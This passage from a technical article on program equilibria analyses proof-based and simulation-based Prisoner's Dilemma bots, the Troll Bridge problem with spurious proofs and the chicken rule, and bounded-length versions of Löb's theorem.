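Oesterheld compares GroundedFairBot to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. GroundedFairBot plays only once, but the chain of simulations takes the place of the earlier rounds.

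Unlike plain FairBot, GroundedFairBot is slightly exploitable. It cooperates with DefectBot with probability δ, so it gets 1 − δ on average and DefectBot gets 1 + 2δ. DefectBot would get the same from a FairBot whose system was inconsistent with probability δ. In both cases, an author does better by defecting if δ is above (b − c)/(a − c). For Oesterheld's payoffs this threshold is 2/3, the upper bound he gives for his program.

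A smaller δ reduces the loss but makes the program slower. When two copies meet, each starts a chain of (1 − δ)/δ simulations on average. With δ = 0.01, the expected loss against DefectBot is 0.01 points, and the average chain against a copy is 99 simulations long.

### Compatibility with proof-based programs

Oesterheld's 2022 note proves that GroundedFairBot and plain FairBot cooperate. The proof also works for FairBot over any system T that proves everything PA proves. Let f be the statement that FairBot over T cooperates with GroundedFairBot, and let g be the statement that GroundedFairBot is certain to cooperate with FairBot over T. T proves each of these lines:

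1. □ᵀg → f, from FairBot's code.
2. f → g, because GroundedFairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. □ᵀg → g, from lines 1 and 2.
4. g, by Löb's theorem.

FairBot finds the proof of g and cooperates. GroundedFairBot either cooperates outright or runs FairBot and copies it, so both get 2. If T is inconsistent, FairBot still cooperates and GroundedFairBot still copies it, so GroundedFairBot's author gets 2 from this counterpart whatever the value of ε.

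A proof about GroundedFairBot must account for its random choices. Oesterheld represents them as a random string of 0s and 1s that the program receives as input. If δ is 1/8, for example, the program cooperates outright when the first three digits are all 0. A proof in PA then needs only two cases, one for strings that begin with three 0s and one for all other strings.

Oesterheld remarks that, for a proof-based program, meeting GroundedFairBot is like meeting its own copy. A program that defects against its copy may therefore gain nothing from the simulation. WaitFairBot defects against GroundedFairBot because it would need to prove its own cooperation, and hence its own system's consistency. With CIMCIC, which looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my counterpart cooperates", the argument doesn't need Löb's theorem, because GroundedFairBot's code directly implies that statement.

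Simulation also helps with PrudentBot's second condition, in the version that requires a proof that the counterpart defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. PA cannot prove that plain FairBot defects against DefectBot, but it can prove that GroundedFairBot does so with probability 1 − δ, because GroundedFairBot runs DefectBot and copies its move. If θ is at most 1 − δ, PrudentBot can therefore use PA for both proof searches and still cooperate with GroundedFairBot.

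### What simulation cannot settle

Simulation can reveal a contradiction in T but cannot rule one out. Suppose a player runs FairBot over T against DefectBot on an ordinary computer. If T is inconsistent, FairBot eventually finds a proof that DefectBot cooperates and returns C, so the player learns that T is inconsistent. If T is consistent and the search has no limit, it never ends. While the search is running, the player can't tell whether it will eventually find such a proof or run forever. Similarly, GroundedFairBot never returns an answer if it runs a counterpart that doesn't halt.

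Running several simulations at once is also difficult. In a game with three players, each program might simulate the other two. If it does so with probability 1 − δ, each simulation starts 2 − 2δ new ones on average. When δ is less than 1/2, this average is more than one, and the simulations can multiply forever.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program stops simulating if the first number is below δ. Otherwise, it removes one or more numbers from the front of the sequence and passes the rest to the programs it simulates. All the simulations then stop at the same number in the sequence. The paper also shows that without shared randomness, simulation cannot produce every equilibrium that is possible when programs compare source code.

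They still consider simulation more practical than proof. If the counterpart is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output, but one can still run it.

Simulation also doesn't show what the counterpart would do if the player acted differently. GroundedFairBot's simulation shows that an inconsistent FairBot cooperates, but not that it would also cooperate with a defector, so GroundedFairBot gets 2 when it could have had 3. Running the FairBot against DefectBot would, like PrudentBot's check, test a different match. A better test would use a version of GroundedFairBot that defects, but Filan points out that it isn't clear how to specify one.

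Oesterheld doubts that the lost point matters much when the counterpart's author has thought about the game. Such an author might choose at random between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot. An agent that defects against CooperateBot would then lose the other program's cooperation. This argument is weaker for an inconsistent FairBot, whose author presumably didn't intend it to cooperate with everyone.

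A proof-based program can at least represent the question of whether its counterpart's proof system is consistent. In the interview, Oesterheld considers a program that first looks for a proof of "if I defect, my counterpart cooperates", and defects if it finds one. This program would exploit CooperateBot, but it has trouble with a copy of itself, because to show that the copy cooperates, it has to prove that the copy's first search fails, and hence that their shared proof system is consistent.

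## Troll Bridge: a counterpart that punishes inconsistent reasoning

A program that reads its counterpart's source code can respond to the reasoning behind an action as well as to the action. *Troll Bridge*, an online post by Abram Demski, describes such a counterpart, a troll that punishes an agent for acting on inconsistent logic. The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), whose consistency hardly anyone doubts, and still passes up a reward it could have taken safely. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat.

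### The bridge and the agent

An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the simplest version, the only dumb reason is an inconsistent proof system. The agent uses PA, so its payoff U depends on whether PA is consistent:

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent crosses** | 10 | −10 |
| **Agent stays** | 0 | 0 |

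PA can prove facts about these payoffs and about the agent's own code. The agent looks for proofs of what each action leads to, starting with the best outcome, and acts on the first line that applies:

```
Agent():
    if PA proves "if Agent crosses, U = 10":   cross
    if PA proves "if Agent stays, U = 10":     stay
    if PA proves "if Agent crosses, U = 0":    cross
    if PA proves "if Agent stays, U = 0":      stay
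    otherwise:                                 stay
```

If PA is consistent, an agent that simply crossed would get 10. This agent stays and gets 0.

### The proof that crossing leads to disaster

Let φ be the statement "if the agent crosses, U = −10". As usual in logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. PA can carry out the following argument:

1. Suppose that PA proves φ and that the agent crosses.
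2. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10 or that crossing yields 0, so PA proves one of these.
3. PA then proves that crossing yields two different payoffs, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. If PA proves that the agent doesn't cross, it also proves "if the agent crosses, U = 10", because the first half is false. The agent's first search therefore succeeds. PA can verify this, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
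5. By lines 3 and 4, PA is inconsistent.
6. The agent is crossing and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U = −10.
7. So if PA proves φ, then φ is true.
8. φ, by Löb's theorem.

The post leaves out line 4, which readers supplied in the comments. Its proof also supposes that the agent crosses, then that PA proves φ, and applies Löb's theorem while the first supposition is still in force. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. For example, if we suppose that PA is consistent, □⊥ → ⊥ follows, but ⊥ does not. The order above avoids this problem because line 7 does not depend on any supposition.

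We can also calculate the outcome by heights. Let c be the statement that the agent crosses. The agent's first search is for a proof of c → ¬□⊥. Its search for "if the agent crosses, U = 0" succeeds only if PA proves that the agent doesn't cross, and in that case the first search has already succeeded. The whole rule therefore reduces to c ↔ □(c → ¬□⊥), which gives:

| | Height 0 | Height 1 and up |
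|---|---|---|
| The agent crosses | true | false |
| "If the agent crosses, U = −10" | true | true |
| "If the agent crosses, U = 10" | false | true |

The agent crosses exactly if PA is inconsistent, which is also exactly when SearchBot cooperates. Because the agent does not cross, "if the agent crosses, disaster follows" and "if the agent crosses, it gets across safely" are both true. PA proves only the first, since the second fails at height 0.

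### Staying, and being certain of the explosion

Demski doesn't object to the decision to stay. An agent that acts only on proof can't cross a bridge whose safety depends on the consistency of its own logic. A discussion under *Pitfalls with Proofs*, another post about the argument, connects this to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If PA proved that crossing yields 10, the agent would cross. PA could also prove that it would cross, and would then have proved its own consistency.

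The objection is that the agent is certain the bridge would have blown up, when at most it should be unsure. If PA is consistent, the bridge is safe for anyone who crosses it, and the agent's action doesn't affect whether PA is consistent. Yet the agent evaluates crossing as if it would make PA inconsistent.

φ is an ordinary "if" statement, and it is true because the agent stays. It isn't a claim about what would have happened if the agent had crossed. But the agent can compare its options only by treating provable "if" statements as predictions, and here the only prediction it can prove about crossing is wrong.

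### Spurious proofs and the chicken rule

The agent starts its search with the best outcomes to avoid a different problem. Suppose there is no troll, crossing always yields 10, and a simpler agent crosses unless PA proves φ. If PA proves φ, this agent stays, which makes φ true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA proves φ, and the agent refuses to cross a safe bridge. CupodBot defects against its own copy for the same reason.

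Such a proof is called spurious. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. The paper's own example is an agent that accepts proofs from another program and takes an action whenever it receives a valid proof that the action is best. A malicious program can therefore steer the agent with a proof that is valid but spurious.

The usual remedy is the chicken rule, under which the agent immediately takes any action that PA proves it won't take. If PA is sound, it then never proves that the agent won't take an action, because the agent would make the theorem false. With this rule, the simpler agent crosses the safe bridge.

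Line 4 of the proof in *Troll Bridge* shows that the agent has the chicken rule built in. If PA proves that the agent won't cross, it also proves that crossing yields 10, and the agent crosses. *Musings on Exploration*, an online essay, describes this as an implicit form of exploration, in which an agent tries an action it would otherwise avoid.

The chicken rule keeps crossing possible by having the agent cross at height 0, where PA is inconsistent. If the agent crosses at no other height, PA's theorems about crossing describe only what happens there. On a safe bridge this does no harm, because crossing yields 10 at every height. On the troll's bridge, height 0 is exactly where the explosion happens. The results are:

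| Agent | Safe bridge | Troll's bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses unless PA proves φ | stays, gets 0 | stays, gets 0 |
| The same agent with the chicken rule | crosses, gets 10 | stays, gets 0 |
| The agent in *Troll Bridge* | crosses, gets 10 | stays, gets 0 |
| Crosses without looking for proofs | crosses, gets 10 | crosses, gets 10 |

The chicken rule protects an agent from spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but an agent that uses it fails at the troll's bridge. Demski calls this a catch-22. A real solution would probably need a theory of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and nobody has a satisfactory one for agents that reason about their own code.

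### Eisenstat's counterexample on proof length

Eisenstat devised the problem to refute one attempt at such a theory, Scott Garrabrant's conjecture that the length of proofs shows what would have happened. Suppose PA has a short proof that an action leads to a certain outcome, and any proof that it leads to the opposite outcome is much longer or doesn't exist. According to the conjecture, the outcome would have followed if the agent had taken the action.

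In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while action 2 always yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves that action 1 yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

The argument uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem directly. Let T be PA plus the axiom that the agent takes action 1 and doesn't get 0. T proves that PA is consistent, since the payoff would otherwise be 0. T also proves that the agent's search succeeded, so that PA proves action 1 yields 10. PA can then prove that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10, which implies the added axiom. So T proves that PA is consistent and already proves the axiom, and hence that T is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, T is inconsistent, so PA refutes the axiom and proves that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0.

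PA has no proof that action 1 yields 10, so the conjecture implies that the agent would have got 0 and that PA would have been inconsistent. Both implications seem wrong. The counterexample also works if the agent searches only proofs up to length n. The misleading proof is very short in this case, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can also prove that action 1 yields 10, by running the agent and showing that it takes action 2. This proof must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

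The post traces the error to the step from "the agent takes action 1" to "its search succeeded". This step is logically valid, but it goes backwards, from an action to its cause. In the standard theory of causal models, an action's effects are calculated by cutting its links to its causes, so imagining a different action changes only what comes after it. The post concludes that logic still lacks a good equivalent of this operation.

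### An agent that weighs risks

An agent that uses probabilities might be expected to do better, since it could treat the inconsistency of PA as a small risk. Demski gives a version in which it still refuses to cross. The agent gives probability 0 to every statement that PA refutes. If PA is consistent, it therefore gives probability 1 to every statement that PA proves. Its rule is:

1. If P(cross) = 0, cross.
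2. If P(stay) = 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff, and stay if the two are equal.

Rules 1 and 2 are the chicken rule in terms of probabilities. The agent needs them because it calculates its expected payoff conditional on crossing, which is undefined if crossing has probability 0. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses under rule 1.

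Suppose again that PA proves φ and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain of φ, so under rule 3 it would expect −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, and would stay. It must therefore have crossed under rule 1, so the troll blows up the bridge. Thus if PA proves φ, then φ is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves φ. The agent therefore expects −10 from crossing and stays.

Staying is no longer defensible on the ground that the agent can't weigh risks. Let q be the probability that the agent would cross for a bad reason. An ordinary calculation gives crossing an expected payoff of

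> 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q,

which is positive if q is below 1/2, the same threshold as for defecting against a FairBot whose system may be inconsistent. If the explosion costs only 0.000001, crossing is the better bet unless q is above about 0.9999999. The agent refuses to cross in all of these cases. WaitFairBot's defection against its copy also ignores the size of the doubt, but WaitFairBot has no probabilities to weigh.

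The agent may well think rule 1 is extremely unlikely to apply. But it is certain that it will cross only under rule 1, so it gives crossing the same tiny probability. If it supposes that it crosses, it is therefore certain that it does so for a bad reason, however unlikely it thought rule 1 was.

### An agent that has crossed safely before

Experience doesn't solve the problem either. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* considers an agent that faces the bridge repeatedly and uses a logical inductor. This program assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time by running a market in which simulated traders bet on the statements. The agent occasionally explores by taking a random action, and the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses while exploring.

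An agent that starts out believing that crossing is bad crosses only when exploring. The bridge blows up every time, which seems to confirm the belief. An agent that starts out believing that crossing is good also ends up refusing to cross. Suppose it has found a proof that crossing on a certain late round is bad, and it crosses on that round anyway. By then its probabilities reflect the proof, so it crosses only because it is exploring, and the bridge blows up. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore make crossing bad, which is what Löb's theorem requires.

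Such an agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each round, until it finds the proof and stops. After that it crosses only to explore, and each crossing ends in an explosion. The agent in the post chooses its policy using an early stage of the inductor, which has found fewer proofs. This can delay when the agent stops crossing, but it eventually finds the proof as long as the stage it uses keeps advancing from round to round.

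*Musings on Exploration* argues that this is an unfair test. Almost every learning method has to try actions with unknown results, and one can design a troll to punish most of these methods. Such a troll interferes with the agent's ability to run experiments, so one shouldn't expect the agent to do well.

The charge of unfairness is a good defence of agents that learn by trial and error without reasoning about proofs. Demski notes that such an agent keeps crossing forever if it starts out optimistic enough, so its failure depends on its initial beliefs. Demski's later post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* says that in a genuine Troll Bridge problem, the agent must refuse to cross whatever its initial beliefs, even though it could simply have crossed. The logical inductor does refuse whatever its initial beliefs, because a proof overrides its record of safe crossings, so the charge of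 unfairness doesn't excuse its failure.

### The comparison with Smoking Lesion

Demski compares the agent's reasoning to the Smoking Lesion problem. In this imaginary case, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking itself doesn't cause cancer. Someone who enjoys smoking has to decide whether to smoke.

Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects and recommends smoking, since smoking does no harm. Evidential decision theory judges an action by what the agent would expect after learning that they had taken it. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so the theory seems to recommend abstaining, which most people find absurd.

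Inconsistency in Troll Bridge has the same role as the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, since it would make both the agent cross and the troll blow up the bridge. The agent refuses to cross because crossing would be a sign of inconsistency. An agent using evidential decision theory and a proof-based agent both add an action to what they already know and see what follows. Demski is generally dissatisfied with how the original smoking lesion problem is set up, and has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion".

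Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory, in a broad sense that covers any theory with a separate account of what would happen if the agent acted differently. Suppose the agent's account predicts 10 for crossing. If PA proved φ, the agent could still cross because it expected 10. This would be a good reason, so the troll would leave the bridge alone and φ would be false. A proof of φ would then no longer make φ true, so Löb's theorem would not apply.

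Demski long resisted this argument because nobody knew what the right predictions were for logical facts. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* accepts part of it, but adds that an agent can be drawn into a series of bets it is sure to lose if its predictions differ from the expectations it gets by supposing that it acts. Demski therefore wants the two to agree in real situations, without the agent computing one from the other. They could then differ inside a hypothetical argument, as they do when we suppose that PA proves φ. This would block the proof, but Demski has not yet constructed an agent that learns such predictions. Writing the prediction of 10 into the code gets the agent across this bridge, but doesn't help with any other decision.

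### Objections to the argument

A proof may start from any supposition, true or false, as long as the conclusion remains conditional on it. The Troll Bridge proof can therefore suppose that PA proves φ, though some readers object that PA is consistent and that this is like supposing that 1 = 2. Löb's theorem then removes the condition. Some readers also suspect that the problem is a paradox like Russell's, but it isn't, because the height calculation has exactly one solution.

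The same argument doesn't work if we replace "U = −10" with an arbitrary statement, such as "1 = 2". Suppose that PA proves "if the agent crosses, 1 = 2". If the agent then crosses, we can conclude that PA is inconsistent, but not that 1 = 2, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. The original argument works because the troll makes the payoff −10 if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

One objection is that real agents have limited time, while Löb's theorem in its usual form covers proofs of any length, so an agent that hadn't found the proof might cross. Some versions of the theorem cover limited searches, and the proof about the bridge is short, so a limit alone is unlikely to make the agent cross. But these versions need extra assumptions, and there is no general guarantee that a particular search will find the proof.

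An agent whose beliefs follow proofs more loosely may escape the problem. A comment on *Musings on Exploration* reports Eisenstat's observation that Löb's theorem fails if □φ means that φ has a probability of at least 0.95. One reason is that ψ may have a probability of only 0.9 even if φ and φ → ψ each have a probability of 0.95. *Passing Troll Bridge* proposes a modified logical inductor that seems able to cross, but calls it "horribly hacky" and leaves one step unproved. The modification limits how much each trader can bet, so the agent might disbelieve a proof that crossing is bad. Demski finds this kind of escape interesting but unprincipled, because following proofs more closely is normally an improvement, and here it makes the agent's decisions worse.

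Another commenter thinks the agent's reasoning is sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the bridge will blow up. Demski replies with an example from chess. A player sees that endangering the queen forces checkmate in four moves, but concludes that the move is bad because only poor players endanger their queens, and a poor player would bungle the checkmate. This reasoning is backwards, because the player has to work out what a move leads to before deciding whether only a poor player would make it.

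In the discussion that followed, Demski conceded that a foolish-looking move can be a fair sign of foolish moves to come. The inference is circular only if those expected mistakes are the sole reason the move looks foolish. The commenter has a good case when the agent acts only on proof. Such an agent crosses only if PA is inconsistent, so an observer who saw it start to cross should expect an explosion. The defence is much weaker for the agent that uses probabilities, which could have crossed as a calculated risk and has no independent reason to think crossing foolish. It is still disputed whether an agent may treat the consistency of its own logic as depending on its action.

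Demski also answers a commenter named Stuart, who objects that the result depends on details of the code, such as the final instruction to stay. That instruction makes no difference for the rule given above. PA can always prove that staying yields 0, so the agent never reaches its last line. Other agents do depend on their defaults, so Demski changes the troll to match. For instance, if the agent that uses probabilities crosses when the expected payoffs are equal, the troll blows up the bridge in that case too, and the proof works as before. This answers the objection for the agents discussed here, though each new agent may need a different troll.

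### The troll as a player in a program game

In the discussion under *Troll Bridge*, Demski suggests that the troll could be the other player in a game such as chess. This player can read the agent's code, and defeats a certain strategy only if the agent chose it for a dumb reason. The idea also works in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The following program is not from the literature, but the height calculation is enough to work out its matches:

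```
TrollBot(X):
    if X(TrollBot) = C and PA is consistent:   return C
    else:                                      return D
```

Cooperating with TrollBot corresponds to crossing the bridge. It yields 2 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while defecting always yields 1. These are the payoffs from the bridge divided by 10, plus 1. If PA is sound, the results are:

| Player's program | Player gets against TrollBot |
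|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 |
| GroundedFairBot | 2 |
| FairBot over PA+1 | 2 |
| Plain FairBot | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 1 |
| CIMCIC | 1 |
| DefectBot | 1 |

The two FairBots act as they do against WaitFairBot because PA+1 can prove that the consistency check passes, but PA can't. A counterpart can act like the troll without being malicious, since a cautious author might add the same check.

Unlike FairBot, which searches only for a proof that TrollBot cooperates, CIMCIC cooperates when PA proves "if I cooperate, my counterpart cooperates". Against TrollBot, its code gives c ↔ □(c → ¬□⊥), where c means "CIMCIC cooperates". This is the same equation as for the agent at the bridge, so PA proves that if CIMCIC cooperates, TrollBot defects, even though TrollBot would cooperate with any program that cooperated.

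TrollBot always checks the consistency of PA, but the troll in the story tests whatever logic the agent uses. If TrollBot checked PA+1 instead, FairBot over PA+1 would also defect, and so would a FairBot over any other consistent system that TrollBot checked. GroundedFairBot avoids the problem by using no proofs, but its cooperation always traces back to a random choice. A TrollBot could treat randomness as a dumb reason to cooperate, as the troll that punishes exploration does, and it would then defect against GroundedFairBot.

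The author of a program can weigh the doubt about PA's consistency from outside the program, and does best to submit CooperateBot against TrollBot if PA is more likely to be consistent than not. A program that evaluates cooperation by supposing that it cooperates, as the agent at the bridge does, can become certain that cooperating leads to the worst outcome, however small the doubt about PA.

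## Programs with a limit on the length of proofs

Most of the programs so far could search through every proof in PA, or consult an oracle that did it for them. A program on a real computer has to stop at some point. If it stops after checking all proofs of up to k symbols, PA can settle whether the search succeeds, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. When the search fails, PA can therefore prove that it fails without assuming its own consistency. The remaining obstacle is that this proof may be too long for a counterpart to find.

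### Löb's theorem with a limit

Write □ₖφ for the statement that PA has a proof of φ with at most k symbols. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such statements, and Critch and colleagues base most of their results on it. It concerns a statement φ(k) that mentions the limit:

> If PA proves that □ₖφ(k) → φ(k) holds for every k above some number, then for every large enough k, PA has a proof of φ(k) with at most k symbols.

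Let φ(k) be the statement that a FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy. If PA has a proof of φ(k) within k symbols, FairBot finds it and cooperates. PA can prove this implication for all k at once, so the theorem applies. With large enough limits, both copies cooperate and each get 2.

The proof of the theorem follows the proof of the version without a length limit, but keeps track of proof lengths. It uses a number g much smaller than k, and a sentence ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g symbols, then φ(k)".

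1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g symbols. PA can verify that proof, and the verification is itself a PA proof, longer than g but still shorter than k. Together they give a proof of φ(k) within k symbols, so φ(k) is true by the assumption of the theorem.
2. Line 1 is exactly what ψ(k) asserts. PA can therefore prove ψ(k) for all large k in one proof of fixed length.
3. To get a proof for a particular k, we only have to insert the number k. In binary this takes about log k symbols (30 for a billion), so for large k the result is shorter than g.
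4. So ψ(k) does have a proof of at most g symbols. PA can verify this too, and φ(k) follows within k symbols.

Critch and colleagues assume that verifying a proof takes a number of symbols proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their own system, where the number of symbols can grow as the 16th power of the length. The weaker bound is still enough because the proofs to be verified are so much shorter than k.

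FairBots with very small limits may not cooperate. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, so a FairBot defects against everyone if its limit is too small to fit the statement that its counterpart cooperates. A small limit can instead make CupodBot cooperate. In an example from Critch and colleagues, a CupodBot with a limit of 10 characters cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0 because the proof that DefectBot defects doesn't fit. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds the proof, defects and gets 1.

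FairBot defects against DefectBot at every limit, because a sound system can't prove a false statement. It cooperates with CooperateBot and with a copy of itself only if the limit is high enough. The arguments show that a high enough limit exists but don't give its value.

Critch and colleagues' programs try every string of symbols in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. Two FairBots that tried the known proof of mutual cooperation first would finish in a fraction of a second. The details of that proof depend on how each programmer wrote their FairBot, so FairBots that face many different counterparts would need a more flexible search.

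### Which results have limited versions

In 2014, Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their theorems would hold for programs with limits on proof length, given the right parameters. In 2022, however, Critch and colleagues wrote that the theorem above covers only some matches between very simple modal agents, and that it was unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to cover the rest.

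In the same paper, they proved that CIMCIC, which cooperates when it can prove "if I cooperate, my counterpart cooperates", cooperates with a copy of itself and with FairBot if the limits on proof length are large enough. They left two problems open: analyzing a PrudentBot with such a limit, and finding a general version of the logic GL that tracks the length of every proof. In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues worked out the outcomes of many more matches, including PrudentBot's, but one at a time, without such a logic.

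They also found a mistake in one of the 2022 examples, which concerns DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my counterpart defects" and otherwise cooperates. DIMCID defects against everyone once its limit is large enough, although Critch and colleagues state that it cooperates with CooperateBot. A proof that DIMCID defects also proves the "if" statement, because "I cooperate" is then false. Such a proof would make DIMCID defect, so by the limited version of Löb's theorem the proof exists. The same kind of spurious proof keeps a simple agent from crossing a safe bridge.

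### How long it takes to rule out a contradiction

Let Con(n) be the statement that no PA proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. If PA is consistent, it proves Con(n) for each particular n, by listing all strings of at most n symbols and checking that none is such a proof. But it can't prove the single statement that Con(n) holds for every n, because that statement is equivalent to the consistency of PA.

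A proof by listing is enormous, since the number of strings grows exponentially with n. Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work from 1979, and Pavel Pudlák, in 1986, showed that even the shortest proof of Con(n) needs at least nᶜ symbols, for some fixed number c greater than 0. If c were 1/2, a proof of Con(1,000,000) would take at least 1,000 symbols. Duclaux and colleagues say it is an open question whether PA can prove Con(n) in about n symbols.

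The proof that two FairBots cooperate with each other grows in length only as a power of log k, so for large k it is far shorter than kᶜ. The difference arises because this proof has to show only that certain searches succeed. A single short proof is enough to show that a search succeeds, whereas showing that a search fails requires ruling out every proof within its limit.

When a search for proofs up to some length fails, there may be no proof of that failure within the same length limit. An example is a program that Duclaux and colleagues call AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so in a sound system the search fails and AntiBot defects. No proof of at most k symbols can show that the search fails and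 AntiBot therefore defects, because AntiBot would have found that proof and cooperated, but a longer proof exists.

### A cautious program with a limit

These lengths matter to a program that checks for contradictions before it cooperates. The following limited version of WaitFairBot is not from the literature:

```
LimitedWaitFairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(LimitedWaitFairBot) = C" in at most k symbols
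       and no PA proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction:   return C
    else:                                                              return D
```

The original WaitFairBot defects against its copy because PA can't prove that the consistency check passes. In the bounded version, the check always ends, and PA can prove in advance that it will find no contradiction. If n stays fixed and k is large enough to leave room for a proof of Con(n), the usual Löb argument works, so two copies cooperate and get 2 each.

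An ordinary FairBot with a large enough limit can predict the cautious program in the same way and cooperate with it. A FairBot with a limit much below nᶜ can't, because any proof that the cautious program cooperates can be extended to a proof of Con(n) with a few more lines. Both programs then defect and each get 1.

The cautious program cooperates with its copy when k is much larger than n, but a check that short gives it little protection. The check would miss a contradiction longer than n but well within k, and that contradiction would lead the program to a false proof that DefectBot cooperates. To be safe, the check should cover proofs somewhat longer than k, so that it catches any contradiction between a false proof about the counterpart and a record of what the counterpart does. But then two copies can cooperate only if PA proves Con(n) in fewer than n symbols, and nobody knows whether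 it can.

### Contradictions beyond the limit

FairBot over an inconsistent system T cooperates with everyone if its search is unlimited. With a limit, it may never reach a contradiction. Suppose that the shortest contradiction in T takes a trillion symbols and that FairBot checks proofs of up to a billion symbols. There is a short proof that DefectBot defects, and combining it with a false proof that DefectBot cooperates would give a contradiction. The false proof must therefore be almost a trillion symbols long, so FairBot doesn't find it. FairBot defects against DefectBot and gets 1, just as it would over a consistent system. Also as it would over a consistent system, it cooperates with other FairBots whose limits are large enough, because the proof of mutual cooperation needs only the axioms of PA.

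This protection is weaker against a counterpart that takes a long time to run, because the record of its run may be longer than the shortest contradiction. For example, SearchBot cooperates only if it finds a contradiction in PA. Suppose that SearchBot stops after checking proofs of up to M symbols, and that T is PA plus the false axiom that PA has a contradiction of at most M symbols. T is inconsistent, because listing the proofs refutes this axiom. But a contradiction in T would give a PA proof, of about the same length, that PA has no contradiction of at most M symbols. The contradiction in T must therefore have roughly Mᶜ symbols or more, for some constant c > 0.

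If M is large enough, the contradiction is far beyond FairBot's limit. But T's proof that SearchBot cooperates takes only a few lines, plus the roughly log M symbols needed to write M. FairBot over T finds this proof and cooperates, so it gets 0, while SearchBot defects and gets 3. A fully consistent system would have been safe, since SearchBot is now sure to halt. For a program with a limit on proof length, having no contradiction within that limit is therefore a weaker guarantee than consistency.

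### A program with two proof systems

Donald Hobson's program with a weak proof system W and a strong one S, proposed as an alternative to PrudentBot, depends directly on a failed search. With PA as the weak system and PA+1 as the strong one, its code is:

```
TwoSystemBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(TwoSystemBot) = C":           return D
    else if PA+1 proves "X(TwoSystemBot) = C":    return C
    else:                                         return D
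```

Without limits, the values by height are:

| | Height 0 | Height 1 and up |
|---|---|---|
| TwoSystemBot cooperates with its copy | false | true |
| TwoSystemBot cooperates with plain FairBot | false | false |
| Plain FairBot cooperates with TwoSystemBot | true | false |

Two copies of TwoSystemBot cooperate and get 2 each. At height 0 every search succeeds, so each copy acts on its first search and defects. PA therefore can't prove that the other copy cooperates, but PA+1 can, because its extra axiom excludes height 0.

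Plain FairBot and TwoSystemBot defect against each other, and each gets 1. A FairBot over a stronger sound system does no better, even though it could prove that PA is consistent. If such a FairBot cooperated, it would have found a proof that TwoSystemBot cooperates. PA could verify by calculation that this proof exists, and so could prove that the FairBot cooperates. TwoSystemBot's first search would then succeed, and it would defect. The FairBot's system would have proved something false, which a sound system cannot do, so the FairBot must defect.

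A weaker W has the same problem as long as it can prove the results of finite calculations. If W can't prove anything, the first search never succeeds and the program is FairBot over S. TwoSystemBot's copy avoids the problem because it cooperates only if one search succeeds and another fails, and PA can't prove that an unlimited search fails.

Limits on proof length could make cooperation with FairBots possible. Suppose that both of TwoSystemBot's searches use PA, the first up to w symbols and the second up to a much larger limit. Against FairBot, the first search must fail. If it found a proof that FairBot cooperates, TwoSystemBot would defect. FairBot cooperates only after proving that its counterpart cooperates, so FairBot would defect too, and the proof's conclusion would be false.

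Now that the first search is finite, a long enough PA proof can show that it fails. If FairBot's limit and the limit of the second search are both large enough for that proof, the match becomes an ordinary one between two FairBots, which should end in cooperation. TwoSystemBot can still exploit CooperateBot if w is large enough for the short proof that CooperateBot cooperates. But TwoSystemBot's author has to guess how far other people's FairBots will search. A FairBot whose limit is close to w may not find the proof it needs, in which case both programs will defect.

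### Why several searches are hard to predict

According to an older argument, no one can predict a program that runs several proof searches without assuming its proof system is consistent. Suppose a program looks for a proof that cooperating is better and for a proof that defecting is better, and acts on whichever it finds first. Applying Löb's theorem would require PA to prove that if there is a proof in favour of cooperating, the program cooperates. PA can't prove this, because if PA were inconsistent, a proof in favour of defecting might come first.

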